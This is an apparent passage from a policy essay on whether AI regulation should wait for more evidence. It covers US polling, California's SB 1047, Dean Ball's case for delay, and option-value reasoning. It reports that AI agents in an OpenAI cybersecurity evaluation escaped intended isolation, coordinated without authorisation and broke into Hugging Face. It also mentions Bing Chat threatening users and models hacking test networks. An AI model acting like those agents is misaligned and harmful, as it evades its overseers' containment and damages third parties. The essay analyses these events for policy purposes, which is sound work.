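Under the standards option, companies would have to build in safeguards, including some to stop their most advanced models from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. The temporary ban would bar systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Under the no-regulation option, users alone would be responsible for anything illegal they did with AI.

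Voters as a group therefore ranked standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. When the only choices were a ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but support for it fell to 21% once standards were an option, so not all of the 63% wanted a ban. The institute concludes that they were mostly rejecting no regulation, which seems right.

The figures also roughly indicate the second choice of people who preferred standards. If the same voters answered all three questions consistently, the 21% who preferred a ban to standards would also prefer a ban to no regulation, so the other 42 of the 63 points for a ban would come from other voters. Likewise, the 8% who preferred no regulation to standards would account for 8 of the 17 points against a ban, leaving 9. Among voters who put neither a ban nor no regulation first, those who would choose a ban next therefore outnumbered those who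 would choose no regulation by more than four to one. This is only an estimate, since some voters were unsure and the institute asked some of its questions to only part of the sample.

Other polls fit the same pattern, in which about two-thirds of Americans support a pause when no milder rule is offered, but far fewer make it their first choice. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal in Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds agreed with it.

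The AI Policy Institute is not neutral. One of its press releases, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), quotes an official of the AI Policy Network who refers to "our polling" and says that "we need AI legislation now." The institute drew its June sample from online panels that people choose to join, so people who never join such panels could not be asked. The institute says that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results, but that was a different survey from the June one.

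The direction of the result probably does not depend on the sponsor or the panel, because pollsters who sample at random also find large majorities for caution. The exact margins are less reliable, because one of the two options mentioned biological weapons and loss of human control, and these alarming risks may well have pushed some voters towards standards.

None of the three options was to wait and regulate later if necessary, which is a bigger weakness for the argument about timing. Many people outside the 8% who chose no regulation over standards might have chosen to wait if the institute had offered that option.

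### When safety costs speed

Several pollsters have asked people to weigh safety against faster progress. Gallup asked in spring 2025 (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Fox News has asked twice (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*; Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The most recent figures are in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026.

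| Pollster | Date | Sample | Choice | Safety | Speed or innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | April to May 2025 | US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News | December 2025 | Registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
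| Fox News | 15–18 May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Put protecting the public interest or promoting innovation first | 80% | 19% |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | US adults | Support or oppose making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI development | 86% | 9% (opposed) |

Respondents favored safety by at least four to one each time, but most of these questions asked them to give up very little. Someone who already thinks AI is developing too fast, as 64% did in the AP-NORC poll, will hardly see slower development as a loss. None of the four questions mentions a specific loss, such as a medical treatment that arrives years later. Gallup's wording also favors safety, because "maintain" suggests that the rules already exist. Its 80% result may reflect opposition to scrapping rules more than demand for new ones.

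Competition with China is a harder test of public support for caution, because 79% of people in the Gallup survey said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a poll of 2,702 registered voters that the firm Change Research ran in April. A majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more of them favoured regulation on those terms than opposed it. In the Harris poll, 66% favoured a bipartisan agency to regulate AI over competing with China. Support for caution thus seems to be lower when the country might lose its lead, but it is still a majority.

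### Would the public wait?

None of these pollsters asked whether the limitations of today's AI justify delaying safety work and regulation. A direct question would mention what AI still cannot do and ask people to choose between writing rules for more powerful systems now and waiting until the dangers are clearer. The polls therefore offer only indirect evidence of the public's view, from answers to related questions.

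The poll question closest to whether regulation should wait is from the Fox News poll of May 2026, in which 40% of voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% called it very urgent. At most 23% considered it less urgent, so few voters seem to want the government to leave the subject alone for now. But "address" could mean holding hearings or requiring companies to report accidents, so a voter could call it urgent and still think it too early to restrict what companies build.

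Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose among four options for what American AI companies should do. 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, 47% wanted them to slow down, and at most 23% chose the other two options. The 30% want evidence of safety before development continues, which reverses the order that the deferral argument recommends.

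Pollsters have asked less about what people think AI can do. In an undated poll by the consultancy Public First, 55% of Americans expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s. They might accept that today's systems are limited but still see little time to prepare. The rest might expect it later, expect it never to happen, or be unsure.

Gallup's survey offers weak evidence that people with low confidence in AI are more likely to want rules. Only 2% of adults fully trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, and another 29% trusted it somewhat. Among people who wanted to keep safety rules, 30% trusted it at least somewhat, compared with 56% of those who put speed first. Many members of the public may see AI's weaknesses as a reason to regulate, unlike defenders of waiting, who see them as a reason to hold off. A system that is bad at assessing loan or job applications,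 for example, can do harm by making biased decisions. However, the question was about fairness, and someone could distrust AI's fairness while thinking it very capable. The 56% figure is also imprecise because the group that put speed first was only 9% of the sample.

Nearly all the polls are also about rules and the pace of development, so they give little idea of whether people want researchers to start working early on the risks of future systems.

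### Do distant dangers distract from present ones?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the objection that talk of catastrophe reduces public concern about present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance so that they could not pick their hypotheses after seeing the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how worried the groups were.

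People who read the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe, but they did not become less worried about immediate harms. Participants overall were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk. These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide. They do not settle whether legislators or newspapers get distracted, because committees have limited time and front pages have limited space. A few headlines also influence people much less than years of coverage.

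Recent polls also show people worrying about both. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. O'Donovan and colleagues advise putting the public's existing concerns ahead of future risks, but this is hard to do because a future risk is now one of those concerns.

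### Other countries

Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people in much of the world. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans thought AI's current effect on society was mixed, but 35% called it negative and only 10% positive. In Ipsos' 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

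*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. Within the United States, however, Navigator found that frequent users were more hopeful than anxious, by 40% to 26%, while 58% of people who rarely or never used AI were more anxious than hopeful. Wealthy countries also differ from poorer ones in many other ways, so heavy AI use may not be what causes their pessimism.

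Demand for AI regulation extends beyond the countries most worried about AI. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the accounting firm KPMG to survey more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Seventy per cent said that AI regulation was needed. In Britain, 48% of people thought in October 2023 that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 38% thought the opposite, according to Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*.

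### How firm the answers are

Wording also affects the results of these polls. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and noticed that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In a Pew Research Center survey, 37% did so, while 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. More people were negative than positive in all five surveys, so Roser trusts the direction of the result more than any single percentage.

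Agreement bias, the tendency to say yes that inflates figures in Field's survey, may also have affected the AI Policy Institute's June poll. In that poll, 82% agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. When the alternative was mandatory standards, only 21% chose to bar systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The two proposals set different thresholds, so agreement bias does not explain the whole gap, but the 82% would almost certainly have been lower if respondents had been offered an alternative.

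CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, gave people arguments for and against a treaty banning autonomous weapons before asking whether they supported it. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against it convincing, and between 74% and 81% found the arguments for it convincing, so many people must have found both sides convincing. The treaty was supported by 74%. Large majorities can therefore still favour caution after hearing the case against it, at least on weapons.

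AI is also a lower priority for voters than their answers about urgency suggest. In Navigator's October 2026 survey, 21% of people put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, while 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. AI's share had risen quickly, from 7% in December 2025 and 11% in August. It was probably close to the August level in May, when 77% of Fox's sample called action on AI extremely or very urgent. People call AI regulation urgent when a pollster asks about it alone, but they rank other issues above it. A politician who ignores AI may therefore lose few votes, which makes it harder to turn these majorities into laws quickly.

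Many of the people who want regulation also doubt the institutions that would provide it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. In the October survey of 2,980 Americans, 59% distrusted the national government to act in society's interest on data centres, and 71% did not trust big technology companies at all. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release, 72% chose independent experts and 48% chose the government. Navigator let people name up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, and 48% named independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies. Most people seem to want somebody more independent than the government to oversee AI, though distrust of government could also be a reason to oppose early laws. A new federal agency, the second most popular choice in Navigator's poll, would take time to set up.

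## The published case for waiting, tested against events

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, and the fight over it produced the most explicit published argument for waiting. Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at George Mason University, thought the bill was premature. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he listed what would have to be true for waiting to be a mistake. Enough has happened since then to check whether those conditions hold.

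### California's bill and the governor's veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have covered models based on their training cost and computing power, and no publicly available model was then big enough to qualify. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), developers of covered models would have had to publish and follow safety protocols, take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling a catastrophe, and build in a way to shut a model down. These catastrophes included biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and, in Ball's summary, damage of around $500 million.

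OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to support it after the drafters adopted some of its suggestions, as Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* recounts. Ball also objected for reasons unrelated to timing. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he predicted that the bill's proposed regulator would lack expertise and face political pressure from groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers.

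Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had already written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. In his veto message, Newsom also asked whether a law should cover models based on their cost and computing power or on the risks they pose.

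The question of which models to cover is partly about timing, because a regulator can estimate a model's training cost in advance, but nobody can test its dangers until it exists. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi replied that the real choice was between making developers build dangerous models safely and letting them build such models unsafely first. Casper and colleagues accept that cost is a poor guide to danger, but think it may be the only workable one until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well. A year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's compromise bill, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53 (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

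### Three things a critic must believe

Most supporters of SB 1047 agreed with Ball that the models of 2024 could not cause a catastrophe. Their worry was that by the time such models existed, it would be too late to control them. Ball thought this worry made sense only if three things were all true:

1. Models will leap from being unable to do much harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Those models will be out of control.
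3. Policymakers will stay indifferent while this happens, probably over six to eighteen months.

He found the leap the most believable of the three. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the size and value of the target than on the attacker's skill, so a model that had only just learned to help hackers could already do a lot of harm. He thought developers were unlikely to lose control, and he did not believe governments would be indifferent. If he was right, waiting would lead to a better law, since legislators could base it on evidence and aim it at the most likely dangers. He also expected the evidence to prompt the federal government to act, and he considered it better suited to the job than California.

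Requiring all three conditions makes the danger of waiting look small. If each had a one-in-three chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be about 4%. The real figure would be higher because the conditions are not independent. A sudden leap leaves developers less time to secure a model and officials less time to respond. The third condition is also too narrow, because a government can care about a danger and still respond late or badly.

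Ball's case does not depend on AI staying weak. In a summary of a later interview, Wiblin reports that Ball puts the chance of general superintelligence within twenty years at 80–90% and still considers most proposals for governing AI premature. In that interview, produced by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ball said his big concern was getting locked into a bad arrangement. Showing how capable AI has become therefore does not refute him. A critic would have to show that he is wrong about control or about how governments respond.

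### Hacking ability in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability, but gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Two months later the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not establish how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

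A sudden jump equal to seven months of progress is much smaller than a leap from harmless to catastrophic. But it matters for timing, because Ball gave policymakers six to eighteen months to respond. A seven-month jump uses up all of the shorter period and more than a third of the longer one.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests show faster change. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended practice network. In December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat its hardest network every time. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never beaten it.

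Tests that a model can only pass or fail exaggerate sudden change, so going from never to always succeeding is weaker evidence of the leap Ball described than it looks. Suppose a break-in takes twenty steps and one mistake ends the attempt. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed in about 1% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in about 82%. The models also faced no defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

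The first condition therefore held only in part. Hacking ability rose in jumps, but the models had already alarmed their developers months before the biggest jump. Ball said in a June 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he had expected models with "scary cyber capabilities" by late 2025 or early 2026.

### Control inside the laboratory and outside it

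Ball's essay lists four ways a dangerous model could end up out of control, any one of which would satisfy the second condition. A developer might release the most advanced model openly from the start, a company might keep its model private but control it badly, open developers might soon catch up and release something equally dangerous, or a hostile state or group might build its own.

Ball was fairly confident about private models because companies can watch how customers use them and cut off anyone who misuses them. A customer who wants help with a weapon would first have to get around the model's safeguards, and he noted that such attempts leave a pattern the company can detect.

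These defences are aimed at customers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI itself was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so OpenAI had no customer to cut off. The evaluation should have kept the agents isolated, but METR investigated and found that they had been communicating without authorisation and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", which is a fair description because it was serious but far smaller than the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Ball had thought a leading company was unlikely to control its models poorly, but to a limited extent OpenAI did.

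By then he had partly moved away from the view that danger begins when customers start using a system. In the June interview, he expected companies to make the most consequential decisions before any public release, too early for rules that apply only on release to cover them.

Open models are also a bigger problem than Ball expected. Anyone can download one, and its developer can't monitor it afterwards or take it back. In 2024 he was thinking mainly of Meta and the French company Mistral, and he trusted their investors, employees and public scrutiny to keep them from releasing anything catastrophic. The best open models now come from China. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind the best private ones in cybersecurity. If that gap applies to Mythos Preview, a downloadable model with similar hacking skills was due in October or November, unless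 developers withheld it. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that he had wrongly expected the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop releasing its top model by the end of March 2026. He added that the Chinese state so far seemed more worried about jobs than about catastrophic risk.

### A government in a hurry

Ball was right that the US government would not stay indifferent. In 2024 he cited the pandemic, when the government took sweeping control of the economy and daily life within weeks, and the emergency powers it already held over AI companies.

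On 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, President Trump signed an executive order on AI. It set up a voluntary programme that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Two days later, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, concluded that the administration had ruled out an AI equivalent of the agency that approves medicines. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the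 result a licensing system in practice.

All of this happened well within six months. But Ball had also expected waiting to produce better rules, and he is one of the sharpest critics of the rules that followed. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he writes that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a model approved. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the export controls came with about 90 minutes' notice and that the official explanation kept changing. He thought the government was motivated by a mix of real security fears, politics and inexperience with advanced AI. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release details of its testing framework. Congress has not passed the federal law Ball hoped for either, and in late November Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of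 Inevitability*, was still urging states to act unless Congress passed one.

Officials seem to need much longer to decide when a model is safe than to stop it. They could force a withdrawal within hours because export controls already existed. But they had no published standard for letting the models back, and doing so took 19 days. Waiting may therefore be fairly safe where a government already has emergency powers, at least against a danger that begins with a model's release. It is much riskier to wait on the testing methods and standards that officials need in order to use those powers sensibly.

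A rushed response also does the kind of harm that Ball feared from early regulation. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argues that AI companies earn their best margins in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay hurts. He proposes regulating companies instead of individual models, with government-certified auditors checking each company against its own published safety framework (SmarterX summarises the plan). SB 1047 would have made developers publish safety protocols two years earlier, a provision Ball liked. After the veto, he told Lawfare's podcast that transparency about safety plans was "just a good idea in general for the industry."

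Wiener told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, in September that "it turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong." That is a fair description of critics who had called the risks science fiction, but less so of Ball, who wrote in 2024 that he would not necessarily be shocked if the evidence came soon. It is also unclear whether SB 1047 would have prevented the July break-in. A duty of reasonable care might have led OpenAI to isolate its agents better, but the company had already meant to isolate them. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but, after the break-in, publicly called for a stronger SB 53.

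A flurry of official action may also not last. In a sceptical essay about the language of AI, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) counts at least one wave of public alarm a year since the open letter of March 2023. The latest followed the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation. Sinha thinks talk of rogue superintelligence misdirects public concern. If so, a government that waits for alarm before acting may well act on the wrong problem.

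### How much evidence, and compared with what?

Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors made a more moderate case for waiting in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), which Casper and colleagues discuss at length. Bommasani's group argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses should meet "a high evidentiary standard". On this view, a government needs strong evidence to ban a kind of model but much less to introduce a reporting form. The group also called for a register of models, testing and incident reports, but did not say what part regulators should play.

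The group proposed four steps: list the ways AI could cause harm, study how much danger AI adds in each, list the possible policies, and draw up a plan that matches responses to circumstances. Casper and colleagues argue that these steps are too vague for anyone to tell when they have been completed, and that an existing database of AI risks already achieves the first. Such a plan looks more valuable after June 2026, when officials restricted models without one. The export controls also fell short of the group's own standard, since they were drastic and the government published little evidence for them.

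Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, sets a more demanding test in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He would keep existing rules until people understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. The idea is partly sound. Hacking, for example, is already illegal, so anyone proposing a new law should be able to say what AI changes.

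Some of the evidence Casado asked for now exists. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the UK institute's hardest network had a median cost of $168, which can be compared with a skilled human team's fee for the same work. But Casado does not say how much understanding would be enough. The baseline for comparison also has to stay fixed. If each new model is compared only with the one before it, ten successive 10% increases in danger will multiply it by about 2.6 without any single step looking alarming.

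### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have objected to basing policy on estimates of catastrophic risk. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they argued that putting a probability on the risk from AGI is not meaningful, because there is no past data to check it against. The same objection applies equally to waiting on the grounds that the probability is low.

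Narayanan and Kapoor make their fuller argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean that AI's effects will be small. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that it does not mean predictable either. Their central claim is that a technology changes society only as fast as people and organisations adopt it, which is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals, for example, do not put a new model in charge of patients as soon as it is released. If they are right, there will usually be a long gap between AI being able to do something in a laboratory and doing it in the world, which will give people time to notice problems and respond.

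This is a good reason to expect long warning times for harms that come from organisations using AI, such as bad medical decisions or lost jobs, but a weak reason to expect them for attacks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have to wait for any organisation to adopt them, and criminals do not have to follow procurement rules. Slow institutions may even help attackers, because defenders have to update old software and train staff.

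Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept much of this. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study how society can adapt to AI. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to stay widely available. They therefore want society to be able to withstand harmful uses of AI, and call this resilience the most neglected defence. They also plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended AI research, to get early warning if it starts to improve itself. In their first test it could not do such research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers it wrote.

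In their essay, they argue against relying mainly on slowing AI down. They say this can buy useful time but becomes an obstacle when people try to preserve everything as it is. Their argument does not support delaying preparation. If institutions change slowly, the essay's recommended reforms and defences will take a long time to put in place and need an early start.

### Cochrane's challenge to the economists

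On 13 July 2026 a group of economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), a statement on AI's effects on the economy. It says that AI could bring a larger and much faster transformation than the Industrial Revolution, and urges policymakers to build institutions that would steer AI to benefit society. The Hoover Institution economist John Cochrane, quoted by Axios, replied, "You must be kidding." He objected to policymakers acting before they had any idea what they were doing.

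In the Cato Institute podcast interview *AI Must We Act Now*, Cochrane says economists have a standard procedure for justifying regulation, which is to identify a market failure, show that a rule could fix it and consider how the rule might go wrong. He thinks the signatories did none of this. He argues that new technologies have repeatedly destroyed some jobs and created more, and that governments can respond to unemployment if and when it appears. He adds that a regulator with power to approve chatbots would soon start censoring them, and that companies with billions invested in AI have an obvious interest in rules that keep out competitors.

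This argument is strong for jobs. Unemployment appears in monthly statistics and usually builds over time, and governments can pay benefits or fund retraining after it starts. He took the same relaxed view in an earlier essay, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* excerpts.

The argument works less well for security. Cochrane points out that early aeroplanes were dangerous too, and that nobody required regulators to tell Orville Wright how to set his flaps. But people could learn from aeroplane accidents because each one harmed a limited number of people, which might not be true of an engineered virus. Cochrane also asks for an example of a market failure, and the Hugging Face break-in is a clear one. OpenAI ran the evaluation, and the attack harmed another organisation that had no part in that decision.

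The blogger cpirrong (2026), in *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, applies criteria that the legal economist Steven Shavell set out in 1984 and favours leaving such cases to the courts, without new regulation. AI companies know more about their products than regulators do, so the prospect of paying damages should lead them to take sensible precautions. California is trying something like this. In November it sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the July attack foreseeable.

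Shavell's criteria also show that lawsuits fail when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $1 billion, so it has too little reason to be careful. Liability is therefore well suited to break-ins like July's, but much less suited to the catastrophes that SB 1047 was about.

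### An observatory first

*Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (prof serious, 2026), an essay by a chartered engineer who works on complex software, makes the most constructive recent case against early rules. The engineer is comfortable with strict safety rules that have a credible technical basis, but not with rules that depend on guesses about what AI might do. The engineer worries about a vicious circle in which uncertainty justifies restrictions that prevent the experiments needed to reduce it. The engineer also worries that systems will be designed around early rules, so that repealing a rule may be easier than undoing its technical effects. This second worry is the Collingridge dilemma applied to regulation itself.

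The essay proposes an observatory to watch how people use AI and detect harm early. The observatory would need expert staff, access to data, and reports of accidents and near misses. It would also need direct contact with authorities that could quickly restrict a use or require changes to a system. They could act on test results and near misses, before anyone is hurt.

An observatory like this would need to be set up early. Companies are unlikely to hand over data and report every near miss unless the law requires it, and a government cannot hire and train specialists during a crisis. The essay argues for delaying restrictions while building the means to watch and intervene now. That is close to what Casper and colleagues recommend, although they direct much of their criticism at people who call for more evidence. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which dangers count as speculative.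 With the July break-in, one of those dangers stopped being speculative within a few days.

### What the evidence leaves out

Casper and colleagues' deeper objection to waiting for evidence is that the available evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI web assistant, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a legal reason not to investigate too closely. Casper and colleagues quote advice to businesses that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw could later help the other side in court.

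Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily test whether a model makes openly hostile statements about a group of people, but subtler bias is harder to detect and often remains after developers have trained the model not to make such statements. Standard tests can also mislead. One study that Casper and colleagues cite found that many tests of harmlessness mostly measured a model's general capability. A government that counts only well-measured harms will tend to neglect the others, even if they are large.

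Casper and colleagues also think researchers' priorities lean towards performance. They cite an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, which found far more emphasis on performance than on users' rights or ethics. They report that most computer science academics in another study had received money from big technology companies or worked for them. These findings give reason to suspect bias but don't show it in any particular result. On some questions the bias could also run the other way, because a researcher who finds a frightening ability in a model gets plenty of attention.

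Ball's career supports the point about disclosure. An independent analyst who wanted policy to follow the evidence, he announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI, partly because he felt he could no longer do his best work without information that only such companies have. Government secrecy has since made it harder to see the evidence from outside. Ball warned in the same interview that officials might test models the public has never heard of against standards they refuse to disclose.

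### The tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with the campaigns that delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels. In both cases, companies funded biased research and insisted that the science was too uncertain to act on. The paper quotes three statements that are hard to tell apart, without naming the speakers, and asks readers to guess which one is about AI. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another is from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the third is from the letter by members of Congress against SB 1047.

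Conflicts of interest exist in the AI debate too. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, including a vice-president of Meta, had company ties that the article did not disclose. A note added later says that several authors had other affiliations but does not name those affiliations.

However, an argument for delay can be right even if the person making it has a motive to delay. Sometimes more evidence is needed, but a reader can't tell that from the claim alone. Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the doubters turned out to be wrong. Cochrane lists cases in which he thinks the alarm was misplaced, such as the predicted population bomb and the fears that held back nuclear power. Each list leaves out the other side's best examples, so neither shows how often a call for more evidence has been a mistake.

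The two industries have also behaved differently. Some AI companies supported SB 1047 in 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic now call for regulation. Cochrane is suspicious of this support because rules can protect large companies from new competitors. Opponents of SB 1047 called it a plot by the big AI companies, even though three of the biggest opposed it. A company's motives can't help us judge a law if they discredit its position whether it supports the law or opposes it.

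Motives matter more when an argument depends on trust, as when a company says its private tests found nothing dangerous and nobody outside the company can check. The history of tobacco is a good reason to doubt such assurances and to require companies to show outsiders the results. It is a much weaker reason to reject the general case for waiting, because anyone can check Bommasani's claim that drastic policies need strong evidence, or Ball's claim that governments respond quickly, without knowing who pays them.

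The two cases also differ in the evidence available. By 1965 smoking was already killing people, and the US Surgeon General had reported in 1964 that it causes lung cancer, so the doubters were denying evidence that existed. The worst dangers of AI have not yet caused any deaths, and some of the people asking for evidence are pointing to a real gap.

The ozone layer is a closer precedent, which Casper and colleagues also mention. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction prompted people to look for it. They could not yet prove that there would be harm, but they could start taking measurements before any occurred.

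## Decision models of acting now or later

In 1974, economists worked out when it is worth waiting for better evidence. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it untouched. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, looked at a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. They found that if one choice is permanent and more information is coming, the reversible choice is worth more than a comparison of average outcomes suggests. This extra value, called option value, is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more.

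Suppose a road through a forest is worth 60, and the forest is worth either 20 or 90, with equal odds. In five years people will know which. The forest's average value is 55, so a planner who compares averages builds the road now and gets 60. A planner who waits builds only if the forest turns out to be worth 20, and so gets either 60 or 90, an average of 75. Waiting is therefore better unless five years without the road cost more than 15. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain values with averages make permanent choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

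Waiting has this value only if people learn something in the meantime. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, treats the chance to learn as a separate condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that delay has drawbacks too, because it often loses benefits gradually and sometimes misses the moment when an action would have worked. A government that waits five years for evidence about AI but pays nobody to collect it incurs these losses and learns little.

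### Two decisions that are hard to undo

Option value can support opposite policies on AI, depending on the decision. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, so option value favours holding the model back. But a law can also be hard to repeal, in which case option value favours delaying it.

Laws differ a lot in how easily they can be changed. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares four sets of AI rules. President Trump revoked the American executive order of October 2023 after fifteen months. The European Union's AI Act is much harder to amend, although officials can change some of its provisions without a new law. Even so, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

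A rule can have permanent effects even if it is later repealed. The OECD notes that a policy's costs can be irreversible when people spend money on equipment with only one use, such as fishing boats. The engineer who proposed an AI observatory had the same worry about systems designed around early rules. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, adds that the first companies in a market can lobby for standards that suit their own technology and shut out better approaches.

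The label "irreversible" is therefore too crude to settle the matter. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. It is more useful to ask how hard each mistake would be to correct. A legislature can repeal a reporting rule in a year or two, with some paperwork wasted, but it cannot take back a downloaded model that helps people make weapons. A ban that drives a line of research out of a country falls somewhere in between.

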